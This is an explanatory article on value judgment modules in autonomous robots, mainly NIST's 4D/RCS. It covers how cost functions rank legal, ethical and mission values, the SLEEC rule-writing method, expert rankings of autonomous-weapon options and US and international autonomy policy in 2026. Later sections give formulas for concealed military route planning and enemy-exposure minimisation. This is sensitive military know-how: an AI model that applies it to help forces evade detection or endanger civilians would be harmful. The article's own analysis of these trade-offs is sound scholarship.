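# Value judgment modules in autonomous robots: ranking legal, ethical and mission values when they conflict

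## What a value judgment module does in a robot

A value judgment module is the part of an autonomous robot's control software that assigns cost, benefit, risk and importance to the situations the robot perceives and the plans it could carry out. Other software proposes the plans and drives the motors, while the module supplies the scores used to compare the plans. The term comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where James Albus and his colleagues developed control systems for factory robots, undersea vehicles and, later, unmanned army vehicles.

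The scores matter most when a robot cannot do everything people want from it. Suppose a small robot is carrying a prescription from a pharmacy to a patient across town. The pharmacy has promised delivery within half an hour, so speed is a mission value, something the task's owner or commander wants. A city ordinance bans delivery robots from the bicycle lane, and obeying it is a legal value, one that rests on a public authority's rule. The sidewalk is narrow, and at full speed the robot would force a man on crutches toward the curb. Avoiding that is an ethical value, which concerns the people a plan affects, whether or not a law protects them. The robot can satisfy all three values on most days, but when roadworks close half the sidewalk, it has to take the bicycle lane and break the ordinance, squeeze past the man, or wait and deliver late. This is a value conflict, in which no available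 plan satisfies every value the robot is meant to satisfy. The software chooses among the three outcomes using the scores its designers gave them.

### The four functions of 4D/RCS

*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) sets out the NIST design at length for military unmanned vehicles. They wrote it for Demo III, a US Army Research Laboratory program of experimental driverless ground vehicles, and for the larger force of manned and unmanned vehicles that the Army then planned. Their "reference model architecture" specifies which software parts such a vehicle needs, what each does and how they exchange information. The name 4D/RCS combines NIST's Real-time Control System (RCS) with a "4-D" (space plus time) method of machine vision from the Bundeswehr university in Munich.

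The architecture uses the same kind of control node at every level of command, from a single motor up to a battalion, and most nodes contain the same four functions.

Sensory processing turns raw signals from cameras, laser rangefinders and other sensors into objects and events, partly by comparing the signals with what the system expected. World modeling maintains the world model, the robot's internal picture of its surroundings and itself, which includes maps, lists of objects with their attributes, rules of physics, and the state of the vehicle. Other functions can query it for the present state of the world ("What is?") or for a simulation of what an action would bring about ("What if?"). Behavior generation is the NIST name for the planner, the software that proposes plans and carries out the chosen one. Value judgment evaluates both the perceived situation and the simulated results.

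The value judgment module scores what the world model gives it, and the world model can be wrong. Albus and colleagues treat each object in the world model as a hypothesis. The system may mistake a camouflaged tank for a clump of bushes, in which case the module scores a route past the tank as if it were harmless. If predictions from that hypothesis keep failing, its probability drops below a threshold and the system tries another.

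### The planning loop

An unmanned supply truck shows how the functions work together. It must bring water to a platoon by dusk, and it can take either a road across open country or a longer track along a tree line.

The loop begins when a task arrives from the level above. A job assignor inside the planner divides the task among the available agents, which for a single truck are subsystems such as driving, cameras and radio, and allocates their resources. A scheduler then drafts a plan for each agent, in which actions alternate with the states they should produce. For the driving subsystem, the plan is a series of waypoints, which might run down the road in one draft and along the trees in another. The planner sends each draft to the world model, which simulates the likely result. The value judgment module applies a cost function to the simulated actions and states and returns an evaluation.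 A plan selector loads the draft with the best evaluation into a buffer, from which an executor issues commands to the level below.

For routes, the scoring works through a cost map. Each cell of the map carries an estimated cost or risk of being in that patch of ground or crossing it, and the planner searches for the cheapest path. On the Demo III vehicles a map had about 256 by 256 cells. In its simplest form the cost of a route is a sum over the cells it crosses:

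C(route) = Σ c(cell)

For motion that the software treats as continuous, the sum becomes an integral of cost along a path through the vehicle's possible states.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the road crosses 40 cells with a penalty of 1 each, and the track crosses 60 cells with a penalty of 2 each because the going is slower. The road totals 40 and the track 120, so the truck takes the road. Then a report arrives that enemy contact is likely. The module raises the penalty for open road cells to 5 and leaves the sheltered cells unchanged. The road now totals 200, so the truck takes the track, even though the search procedure is the same. Albus and colleagues give a very similar case, in which a vehicle chooses between open road and tree cover depending only on whether contact is likely.

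The loop runs continually, and each level usually produces a new plan in about a tenth of the time its current plan covers, so plans don't go out of date. Meanwhile, the executor compares the vehicle's progress with the planned state. If the difference is negligible, it moves on to the next step. If the difference is moderate, it corrects the steering or speed. If the difference is outside the permitted range, it immediately runs a stored emergency routine while the planner starts on a replacement.

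In the first moment of an emergency, the truck runs a stored routine without first simulating and scoring candidate plans, so the routine must already include any legal or ethical limit that should hold in that moment. The ordinary loop also has gaps, because the module scores only the plans the planner proposes and can count a harm against a plan only if the world model predicts that harm.

### What the module computes

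Albus and colleagues define value judgment as a process that "computes value, determines importance, assesses reliability, and generates reward and punishment."

The module first estimates the cost, risk and benefit of each plan, which the selector needs to choose between them. It uses the same estimates to set limits on risk and decide how aggressively or cautiously the vehicle should pursue a goal. It also assigns values to objects and areas of ground. A friendly object can be rated for how useful it is, how vulnerable it is, and how much it needs defense or rescue. An enemy object can be rated for how dangerous it is and how aggressively it is likely to act. An area of ground can be safe or risky to occupy, easy or hard to cross, and worth defending or not. Designers may fix these values in advance, or the module may compute them as circumstances change. For example, an object is worth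 less once it is damaged, and the sound of an approaching helicopter is good if the helicopter is friendly and bad if it is an enemy's.

The module judges how reliable information is by comparing what the world model predicted with what the sensors then observed. From the correlation and variance, it derives confidence values for individual variables and for parts of the visual field. A planner can use these values to distinguish a well-surveyed road from one that is only a guess. The module also labels perceived states and events as reward or punishment, and a system that learns can use these labels to adjust its later behavior.

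A vehicle cannot process everything around it, so the architecture concentrates computing power on important objects and masks out the rest. An object is important if the current task names or needs it, or if it is unexpected, unusual or out of limits. A person standing quietly beside the track may meet neither condition, in which case the software could filter that person out of detailed processing before it scores any plan. To make the truck keep well clear of bystanders, a designer would then have to mark people as important regardless of the mission.

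### How the values change by level

The levels of 4D/RCS differ mainly in how far ahead they plan, by roughly a factor of ten from one level to the next over most of the range. They also differ in what counts as a cost. The table lists the planning horizons that Albus and colleagues suggest for each level and their examples of what value judgment evaluates there.

| Level | Plans ahead | Controls | What value judgment evaluates |
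|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Servo | 50 milliseconds | single actuators | jerk or acceleration |
| 2 Primitive | 500 milliseconds | steering, braking, camera pointing | jerk or acceleration |
| 3 Subsystem | 5 seconds | driving around obstacles | energy or time |
| 4 Vehicle | 50 seconds | one whole vehicle | energy or time |
| 5 Section | 10 minutes | a few vehicles | risk or exposure to enemy action |
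| 6 Platoon | 1 hour | ten or more vehicles | risk or exposure to enemy action |
| 7 Company | 5 hours | 40 or more vehicles | cost, risk and benefit of tactical options |
| 8 Battalion | 24 hours | 160 or more vehicles | cost, risk and benefit of tactical options |

The bottom two levels aim for smooth motion by limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Concealment can be evaluated only in plans long enough to include a choice between woods and open ground, so a controller that plans half a second ahead could not use it.

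A higher level passes its values to lower levels as settings in its commands. Albus and colleagues give a sample data structure for a command to drive to a hill crest. It includes a stealthiness setting from 1 to 100 percent, a speed limit in meters per second, and the position, heading and arrival time. The driving software can follow the speed limit without information about whether it comes from a traffic code, concern for people nearby or concern for the axles.

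Each vehicle also carries copies of its superiors' control nodes, up to three levels up. When the radio link fails, these copies estimate what the section, platoon or company commander would have ordered, based on the commander's priorities at the time contact was lost.

It is not obvious which of these levels should score legal and ethical values. A speed limit constrains what the truck does within seconds, while the decision to send it past a school is part of a plan that covers ten minutes or an hour. A child who runs into the road appears within the five-second horizon of level 3. The example value at that level is energy or time, and safety depends on how the path planner treats obstacles. A designer who adds a rule has to decide which levels score it. If only the upper levels do, the quick decisions at lower levels may not reflect the rule.

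Much of the upper half of the table had been specified but not built in 2002. Albus and colleagues, who developed the system, report great success with planning on the Demo III vehicles at the vehicle level and below. They state that very little existed at the section level or above, where they assign exposure to enemy action. The working world model consisted mainly of terrain maps whose cells the software had classed as road, grass, water or obstacle, with slope and roughness attached. Work on representing moving objects had only begun. A module can use such a map to evaluate the difficulty of crossing a ditch, but the map provides little information for evaluating danger to a person.

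### The idea's origin in a theory of intelligence

*Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) proposed the same four functions eleven years before the Army document, as the elements of any intelligent system, animal or machine. It also describes the same loop, in which behavior generation hypothesizes plans, the world model predicts their results, value judgment evaluates the results, and the system proceeds with the plan that has the highest evaluation. Albus drew on control systems that NIST had built since the mid-1970s, but for value judgment he drew mostly on the psychology of emotion and the neurophysiology of the limbic system, a group of brain structures concerned with emotion.

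Albus defined emotions as biological variables that estimate good and bad, priorities as estimates of importance, and drives as estimates of need. An animal's hunger is a drive, and the equivalent in a machine is its remaining fuel or battery charge. He used this comparison to argue that a machine with no way to rate outcomes has no basis for choosing one action over another, "even to turn right rather than left." He was answering the many people who held that machines could not or should not have anything like emotion.

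In his 1991 theory, Albus let "good" be a weighted sum, or a sum over space and time, of all the other positive values attached to an object, and "bad" the same for the negative ones. A weighted sum multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results into a single score, so any value can be traded for any other at some rate. The theory gives no special standing to values that come from law.

Albus defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and appropriate action as action that increases the probability of success. He placed the criteria of success, and so the source of a robot's values, outside the system. Natural selection sets these criteria for animals, and designers, programmers and operators set them for machines. On this account, a robot cannot work out what counts as success just by being more intelligent. With a better world model, it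 can predict more accurately what will happen to a man on crutches, but someone must already have decided how much that matters.

### Robots without a value judgment module

A robot can act sensibly without a value judgment module. In the purely reactive designs that Rodney Brooks championed from the mid-1980s, the robot responds directly to its current sensor readings, without a central model of the world or a simulation of alternatives. Reactive control is fast, but it cannot compare two routes whose difference will show only in half an hour.

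The Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), which Julio Rosenblatt developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, also scores actions, but it divides the scoring among several independent behaviors, such as "go to goal" and "avoid obstacle". A central arbiter generates the actions the robot could take in the near future, and each behavior votes on them according to how useful they are for its own purpose. A mode manager can give some behaviors' votes more weight. In one version, the behaviors instead mark useful and harmful places on a shared map, and the arbiter evaluates each candidate path using the values along it. This version resembles a NIST cost map, except that the values come from many behaviors instead of one cost function.

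DAMN needs no hierarchy, and its behaviors can work at different speeds without waiting for one another, but the ranking of values is hard to find. Suppose the delivery robot had a "keep out of the bicycle lane" behavior. The mode manager's weight would determine how much its vote counted, and "go to goal" and "avoid obstacle" together might outvote it. To learn which values take priority, an engineer would have to study the weights and the way each behavior scales its votes. A value judgment module gathers the scoring at each level in one place, where someone can read and change it. But it is no better at preventing violations of the ordinance, because a cost function that adds up all the costs can override the ordinance just as the votes can.

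### Where law and ethics enter

The 2002 document tightens the definition of appropriate action. Where Albus had written "increases", Albus and colleagues write that an appropriate action is one that "maximizes the probability of successfully achieving the mission goals." In symbols, the system should choose

a* = argmax P(mission goals achieved | a)

that is, the action a with the highest probability of mission success. If one plan has a 91 percent chance of success and another 90 percent, the definition favors the first, even if the first breaks a law and the second does not.

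Under this definition, mission goals may include anything, so a commander could order the truck to deliver the water without entering a certain area. But entering the area would then count as a failed mission, just as delivering nothing would, because the formula doesn't measure how serious a breach is. Spending ten seconds ten meters inside the boundary and parking in the middle for an afternoon would both be failures. The person who writes the order must also think of every such condition beforehand.

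Law enters the architecture mainly as rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a force may fight. Human commanders set these rules, and the tactical planning software uses them, along with military doctrine, to select a mode of operation. According to Albus and colleagues, the value-driven design assures that vehicles will always obey direct orders and, when out of contact, will respect the goals, priorities and rules of engagement that commanders have set. Such obedience keeps a vehicle within the law only as far as the orders do, and rules about fighting offer little guidance for an unarmed supply truck.

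Albus and colleagues explain that the cost of traveling between two points may depend on direction, giving a one-way street and the slope of a hill as examples. The planning graph represents both driving the wrong way down the street and climbing the hill as higher costs on a link. This is convenient for route-finding, but it also means that the robot will break the traffic law if its mission is urgent enough, just as it would climb the hill.

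In quiet conditions, the supply truck's road scored 40 and the track 120. Suppose a ceasefire agreement then closes part of the road to military vehicles, and an engineer adds a penalty of 90 for entering the closed zone. The road now scores 130, so the truck takes the track. Then it rains, and mud raises each cell of the track from 2 to 2.5. The track now scores 150, so the truck drives through the closed zone. The weather has changed the result, although nobody has reconsidered the ceasefire. The engineer could raise the penalty to 900, or could write the ceasefire as a veto, a rule that removes a plan from consideration whatever its other merits.

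The track runs behind houses where families are sheltering, and a military truck may draw fire toward them. Suppose no rule forbids this route. The track scores higher on mission values whenever the enemy is near, because the trees hide the truck. The danger to the families affects the score only if the world model represents them as people and someone has assigned a penalty for endangering them. If both are true and the ceasefire still closes the road, every route to the platoon violates either a legal or an ethical value, and turning back leaves the soldiers without water.

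## Listing the values and deciding who ranks them

Before an engineer can set penalties for the closed road or the families behind the trees, someone has to list the values the supply truck must respect and the authority behind each one. The authority determines who may change an entry later. For example, a commander can postpone a delivery but cannot change the terms of a ceasefire between two armies.

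### Law, ethics, orders and ownership

A first list for the truck could look like this:

| What the truck must respect | Authority behind it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out of the closed stretch of road | ceasefire agreement | the parties that signed it |
| Obey one-way streets and speed limits | traffic law | the legislature or road authority |
| Take feasible precautions to protect civilians | law of armed conflict | states, by agreement |
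| Avoid drawing fire toward the families | ethics | whoever approves the list |
| Bring water to the platoon by dusk | mission order | the commander |
| Return the truck undamaged | owner's interest | the owner |

Traffic law is easy to look up but awkward to put into software because much of it consists of exceptions. A police officer's hand signal overrides a red light, and an ambulance with its siren on may do things that a delivery van may not. A robot programmed with only the main rule will wait at a red light even when an officer waves it through.

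The law of armed conflict requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that this law already applies to autonomous weapons, although states have not agreed on a protocol specifically for them. Unlike a speed limit, which gives the engineer a number, "disproportionate" and "feasible" require judgment in each case. Armed forces add their own weapons policies, which are internal orders that the ministry responsible can amend or waive, as it cannot do with a treaty.

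Ethical entries come from professional codes, the people a robot affects and the designers' own judgment, not from an issuing office. They matter most where no law applies or the law permits something harmful. Some are also legal entries. For example, a military lawyer may ask whether the duty to take precautions covers a supply route that draws fire toward houses. If it does, the danger to the families is a legal matter as well as an ethical one, so the entry moves to a different row and the commander has less freedom to set it aside.

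The owner's interest also needs its own row, because the owner and the commander may be different people, and a single entry for "the user's wishes" would hide any disagreement between them. An army might lease the truck from a contractor who wants it back undamaged, while the commander would be willing to lose it to get water to the platoon. In a care home, the company that buys a robot may want short visits, while the resident may want a long conversation.

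### From a principle to a rule

Entries such as "protect civilians" or "respect the patient" are too broad for a planner to use. In 2022, Beverley Townsend of the University of York and colleagues published a method for turning them into rules a programmer can implement. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms the method collects.

The team starts with broad principles and an inventory of what the robot can sense and do. For each principle, it writes a preliminary rule of the form "when X, do Y", where the robot can detect X and carry out Y. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others then look for circumstances in which following the rule would be wrong. Each one becomes an exception, "unless Z", often with an alternative action. The team compares the revised rules, settles any conflicts it finds, and goes through the list again, since a new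 exception can create a new problem.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical care robot that helps a person at home with medication. The robot is meant to follow two principles: respecting the user's autonomy by obeying their instructions, and preventing harm by making sure they receive critical medicine. When the user refuses a critical dose, the robot cannot fully follow both principles, and the urgency of the dose affects what it should do.

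The following rules are an invented illustration of how a team might work this case through. Respect for autonomy first gives:

*When the user refuses a dose, take the dose away.*

A nurse objects that this is acceptable for a vitamin tablet but dangerous for a heart medicine. The team adds an exception:

*When the user refuses a dose, take the dose away, unless the medicine is critical, in which case call the nurse.*

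The user then objects that she sometimes just wants to finish breakfast first, and a call to the nurse every time would be humiliating. Her doctor confirms that the heart medicine can wait two hours. The rule becomes:

*When the user refuses a dose, take the dose away, unless the medicine is critical, in which case call the nurse, unless the dose can still safely wait, in which case offer it again in an hour.*

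If the user refuses the vitamin at eight o'clock, the robot removes it. If she refuses the heart medicine, the robot comes back at nine, and if she is still refusing at ten, when the two hours are up, it calls the nurse. The other kinds of norm would add further exceptions. A robot might lower its voice when visitors are present (social), check whom it may tell about a refusal (legal), comfort a user who is crying before it mentions pills (empathetic), or ask the doctor about a later dose for someone who is fasting (cultural).

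Each "unless" in the finished rule records a decision, and a reader can ask who made it. In this version the robot never forces a dose on anyone, so the team has let autonomy limit what the robot may do to prevent harm. Whether a medicine is "critical" is another decision, which the prescribing doctor should make and enter as data, because the robot can't tell by looking at the tablet.

Townsend and colleagues insist that the people involved make the moral choice and that the robot only carries it out by following rules written beforehand. They do not claim that a choice made this way is morally correct. A careless team could follow every step and still produce a bad rule, though a critic could at least find the line where it went wrong. If two finished rules still conflict, someone must decide which takes priority. Software can search a large rule set for such conflicts.

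### Expert panels before and after a discussion

The SLEEC method relies on people being able to say which values matter in a given case. Researchers examined this for autonomous weapons by having experts rank the same options twice, with a discussion of values in between. They invited 33 experts from the military, the Dutch defense ministry, research, policymaking, industry and a nongovernmental organization, and 14 took part. The participants met online in panels of six and eight. A problem with the questionnaires made one participant's answers in each panel unusable, which left 12 sets.

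In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft is protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 meters from them. The participants ranked six options:

- A: The aircraft recognizes weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more.
- B: It recognizes the weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: It recognizes the weapons and attacks automatically.
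- D: It also identifies the three people behind the rock, with 99 percent confidence, as members of an opposing group, and attacks automatically.
- E: It makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack.
- F: None of these options is acceptable.

Participants received the first part of the survey three days before the session. They wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each of the six options and ranked the options. During the session, they marked which of 16 listed values each option involved and whether the option promoted or threatened each value. They discussed the values and then ranked the options again. A Borda count combined the rankings by giving each option points for its position on every participant's list and adding them up.

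The first combined order, from most to least acceptable, was A, B, E, C, D, F. In the second, only C and D swapped places, so after the discussion the panels found an automatic attack slightly more acceptable if the aircraft had identified its targets. The three options that left the decision to fire with a person ranked highest in both rounds.

The swap is weak evidence that discussing values changes people's rankings. With 12 participants, a few people could have caused it, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to.

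The participants' comments on the list of values are more useful to a designer. The list had 16 values, including proportionality, but participants said it lacked distinction and precaution, among others. Both are basic duties under the law of armed conflict, and the researchers left them out even though they had drawn on published literature and a pilot group. An engineer who writes the truck's list alone could easily leave out something just as basic.

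The participants also interpreted the same facts differently. An expert in computer vision considered 99 percent confidence too uncertain to rely on, while military participants thought it indicated greater reliability. The military participants also judged the scenario by rules of engagement and hostile intent. Because the researchers had fixed the six options in advance, nobody could propose another, such as moving the soldiers back. An engineer could not convert the rankings into weights, because ranking the options does not show how much each person cared about safety, human control or other values.

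### Whether law should come before ethics

The legal and ethical values on the list may conflict. One school of thought would always rank law first. Law is public, so anyone can read it and challenge it, and courts can enforce it. Following it also makes the robot predictable, since a cyclist who knows the ordinance can expect the robot to stay out of the bicycle lane. Ethical views differ from person to person, and a company that built its own views into ten thousand robots would in effect be making law for the streets they use.

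Critics answer with cases where obeying the law would hurt someone. In one, a child falls in front of a robot that can't stop in time, and the robot can avoid the child only by crossing a solid line, which the law forbids. A robot that always puts law first would hit the child. In a worse case, a government orders household robots to report people who are hiding from persecution, and the same robot would report them.

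Supporters of the law-first view can reasonably answer the first case by pointing out that many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a minor rule to prevent a much greater harm, so a robot that crosses the line may be acting within the law as a whole. On this view, the engineer's mistake was to enter the ban on crossing the line without its exceptions. But such exceptions usually require comparing the two harms. The robot has to do this in a fraction of a second, using whatever value its designers have assigned to a child's safety, while a court can do it months later. Applying the law then depends on the same ethical scoring that supporters of the law-first view had hoped to avoid.

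A more cautious objection is that a robot allowed to break the law whenever it predicts a serious harm will sometimes do so because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a child. This is a reason to restrict the exceptions to harms that the robot can detect reliably. The objection does not apply to the informer robot, which would make no mistake about what it saw.

In 1946, after the Nazi period, the German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed a way to rank law and justice when they conflict. He argued that enacted law should prevail even when it is unjust, because legal certainty is itself valuable, unless the injustice becomes intolerable. He was writing for judges, who can hear arguments about what is intolerable. For a robot, someone must define that threshold in advance, which is hard for laws that persecute people but fairly easy for a rule against crossing a solid line on the road.

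Another possibility is to let ethics add restrictions but never remove them, so the planner would keep only the plans that satisfy both the legal and the ethical entries. This protects the families when no law does, because the ethical entry rules out the track and the truck can use the road. It also prevents a designer from using ethics as an excuse to ignore an inconvenient ordinance. It fails when every lawful plan causes serious harm, as with the child, and when no plan passes both tests, as with the truck once the ceasefire has closed the road.

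The stronger case is for most everyday robots to follow the law by default, with a short, published list of exceptions for serious physical harm. This approach doesn't settle who should write the exceptions.

### Engineers, commanders, legislators and the public

Engineers make some of these decisions even when nobody has asked them to. For example, they set how confident the software must be that a shape is a person before it treats it as one. With a higher threshold, the truck brakes for bushes less often but fails to brake for children more often. Engineers also know which rules the sensors can support. But the people the truck could hit did not appoint the engineers and cannot remove them.

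The US government has moved to limit what suppliers can decide about military systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It ties this control to the chain of command from elected leaders to the people who carry out the mission. Under such a contract, a manufacturer that wanted the supply truck to refuse routes past houses would have to offer that feature openly rather than add it quietly in a later update, and the army could decline it.

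The argument for letting commanders rank the values is that they know the situation and answer for the result. They know how long the platoon can last without water, which no engineer could have known when the truck was built. But their superiors will ask whether the water arrived, so they have a reason to give the families too little weight. A commander who can lower that weight during the mission might do so in good faith whenever it is inconvenient.

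Legislators have the best claim to settle conflicts between the public and the robot's owner, because voters can replace them. But they act slowly and in general terms, and much of their work on military robots consists of questioning decisions that others have already made. After the White House ordered a fast revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force.

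The public includes the people whom a robot may injure, so it has a claim to be consulted directly. Its answers may depend heavily on the question and on who is asked, as the disagreement over 99 percent confidence suggests. Townsend and colleagues propose that the people who choose the rules use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which they choose without knowing what position they will hold under those rules. Someone ranking the truck's values would have to accept that he might turn out to be the commander, a thirsty soldier or a mother behind the trees. Townsend and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who reason this way more often favor whoever is worst off, but those ranking the truck's values would still have to decide whether that is the soldier or the mother.

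These groups can divide the work of writing and ranking the list. Legislators can set the outer limits and their exceptions, while commanders and owners rank mission values inside those limits. People who live along the route can help write the ethical entries, and engineers can report which entries the robot cannot detect. The difficult part is ranking an ethical entry against a mission order when the law does not settle which comes first. A named official should sign for that decision, since otherwise an engineer will make it by choosing a number.

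### What binding rules require in late 2026

The main US document on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, first issued by the Pentagon in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on January 25, 2023. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with remote or onboard operators. It does not cover unarmed supply trucks, although the law of armed conflict still binds an army that uses them.

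The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This requirement does not rank values. The Department of Defense lists other conditions in its announcement of the 2023 version: compliance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement; adequate performance under realistic conditions; and consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the revision left key terms ambiguous.

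The original policy required an autonomous weapon either to pass a senior-level review or to qualify for an exemption, but it did not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under both versions, the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need," reports Breaking Defense, a trade publication. A Pentagon spokesperson told it in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the review. The policy also applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out.

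NSPM-11, dated June 5, 2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but no update appears to have been made public, so the 2023 text is the latest an outside engineer can consult. An update could change which weapons the policy covers, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions.

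Other US documents have moved toward faster and more autonomous action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees AI systems initiating actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a September memo on counter-drone weapons that calls for lawyers to finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

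International law gained no new binding rule on autonomous weapons in 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide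 by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure.

Civilian robots are subject to traffic codes, product safety law and local ordinances, most of which set no priorities for cases of conflict. Germany's Road Traffic Act is an exception. Since a 2021 amendment, it has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life when some harm is unavoidable. If every option puts human lives at risk, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

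The act also covers ordinary conflicts between completing a journey and obeying the law. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state and propose possible maneuvers to a human supervisor. The act applies to motor vehicles, but a delivery robot built on the same principle would stop at the roadworks, stay out of the bicycle lane, and ask a person what to do, even if this made the prescription late.

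## Trading time against concealment with weighted costs

A commander may want water delivered quickly and out of the enemy's sight without saying how to weigh these two mission values against each other. The supply truck needs that weighting to choose between a fast, open road and a slow, sheltered track along the trees. *Value-Driven Behavior Generation for an Autonomous Mobile Ground Robot* (Balakirsky and Lacaze, 2002) describes a planner for the US Army's Demo III program that follows the NIST architecture and makes such trade-offs by adding up weighted costs.

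### From map layers to a cheapest path

Balakirsky and Lacaze list several facts the planner needs about each patch of ground: terrain characteristics, lines of sight to enemy positions, and the cost, benefit and risk of traveling on roads. These are like transparent sheets laid over the same map, with one showing slope and ground cover, another the roads, and a third the ground that an enemy could see. Each patch then has several numbers, but a search for the lowest-cost path needs a single cost. Balakirsky and Lacaze call combining the numbers "collapsing a multidimensional model space into a cost space."

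To fill in the visibility sheet, software can draw a straight line from the lookout's eyes to the truck's roof in each cell and compare the line's height with the ground beneath it. Suppose the eyes are 32 meters above sea level and the roof is at 12. Halfway along, the line is at 22 meters, so a ridge there hides the truck if it rises above that height. If the enemy's position is a guess, the software can repeat the check from each likely position and record the share from which the truck would be visible.

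Balakirsky and Lacaze also put constraints on the planning graph, the network of positions and moves that the search may use. With a constraint, a designer can delete a cell under deep water before the search begins. The search then can't route the robot through that cell under any weights, whereas it might still choose a cell that only had a high cost.

Every remaining segment of a path gets a weighted cost. In simplified form:

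c(segment) = w_time × minutes + w_exposure × exposed minutes + w_road × road risk

An exposed minute is one in which an enemy could see the truck. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its segments. A standard search extends the lowest-cost unfinished route first, and when two unfinished routes reach the same cell, it keeps only the one with the lower cost. Designers usually enter a benefit as a discount on a cost, because a segment with a negative cost would let the planner lower a route's total by sending the truck in circles.

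A high weight on time keeps the truck on the road, and a higher weight on exposure moves it to the tree line, much as the report of enemy contact did earlier. The planner therefore needs no separate routine for following a road. Balakirsky and Lacaze use mission priorities and cost values to produce road following, cross-country driving and stealthy movement. They also produce behaviors for several vehicles, such as bounding overwatch, in which one vehicle advances while another covers it.

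### How recent planners measure exposure

A yes-or-no line of sight treats a lookout 200 meters away like one at two kilometers. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, a planner for tactical ground vehicles, instead make detection depend on distance. It is certain up to a fraction φ of a sensor's range R, then falls to zero at R:

P(d) = (1 − ((d − φR) / (R − φR))²)^p for φR < d < R

With a range of 1,000 meters, φ = 0.2 and p = 1, the chance of detection at 600 meters is 75 percent. If the enemy is equally likely to be 600 meters away or out of range, the expected chance is 37.5 percent. A second enemy with a 20 percent chance of spotting the truck raises the combined chance to 1 − 0.625 × 0.8, or 50 percent.

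Soares and Grilo multiply this figure by the consequence of detection to get a risk r for each cell. The chance of surviving a route is the product of (1 − r) over its cells. Because the search adds up costs along a route, they give each cell the cost −log(1 − r). The route with the lowest total cost therefore has the highest chance of survival.

Their detection formula ignores hills that block the view, a problem they leave to future work. The 2002 planner already used line of sight, so it could favor routes that kept a truck behind a ridge. *Exposure-Length Trade-off Optimization for Obstacle-Aware Intrusion Paths in Heterogeneous Wireless Sensor Networks* (2026) accounts for blocked views, but it looks for the most exposed crossings of a sensor network and leaves stealthy crossings to future work.

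Oerlemans, Shi and Popović (2026), in *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief*, use a cost function close to the truck's problem. Their ground vehicle minimizes

T + βE

where T is travel time, E is accumulated exposure, and β converts exposure into seconds. Exposure accumulates at a rate that depends on the ground, multiplied by the time spent there. They set β at 2,000 seconds, so the vehicle would accept a delay of up to 33 minutes to reduce E from 1 to 0. Under their model, that lowers the chance of detection from 63 percent to zero.

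Exposure grows with time, so a vehicle that moves slowly through cover can end up more exposed than one that crosses open ground quickly. In the starting values that Oerlemans and colleagues use, the typical exposure rate in forest is about a fifth of the rate on a road, but the vehicle drives at only 15 percent of its road speed. Covering the same distance through forest therefore results in about a third more total exposure. The forest becomes worthwhile when it lets the vehicle avoid a known threat zone, which multiplies the exposure rate by 6.52.

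Oerlemans and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated missions on a map five kilometers square, with drones scouting ahead for hidden threats. Their method reduced the vehicle's exposure by 38 percent compared with a planner that rerouted using only terrain types and detected threats. The simulation assumed noise-free observations and instant communication. In further tests, noise and delays lowered performance, but the methods ranked in roughly the same order.

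### Three routes to the platoon

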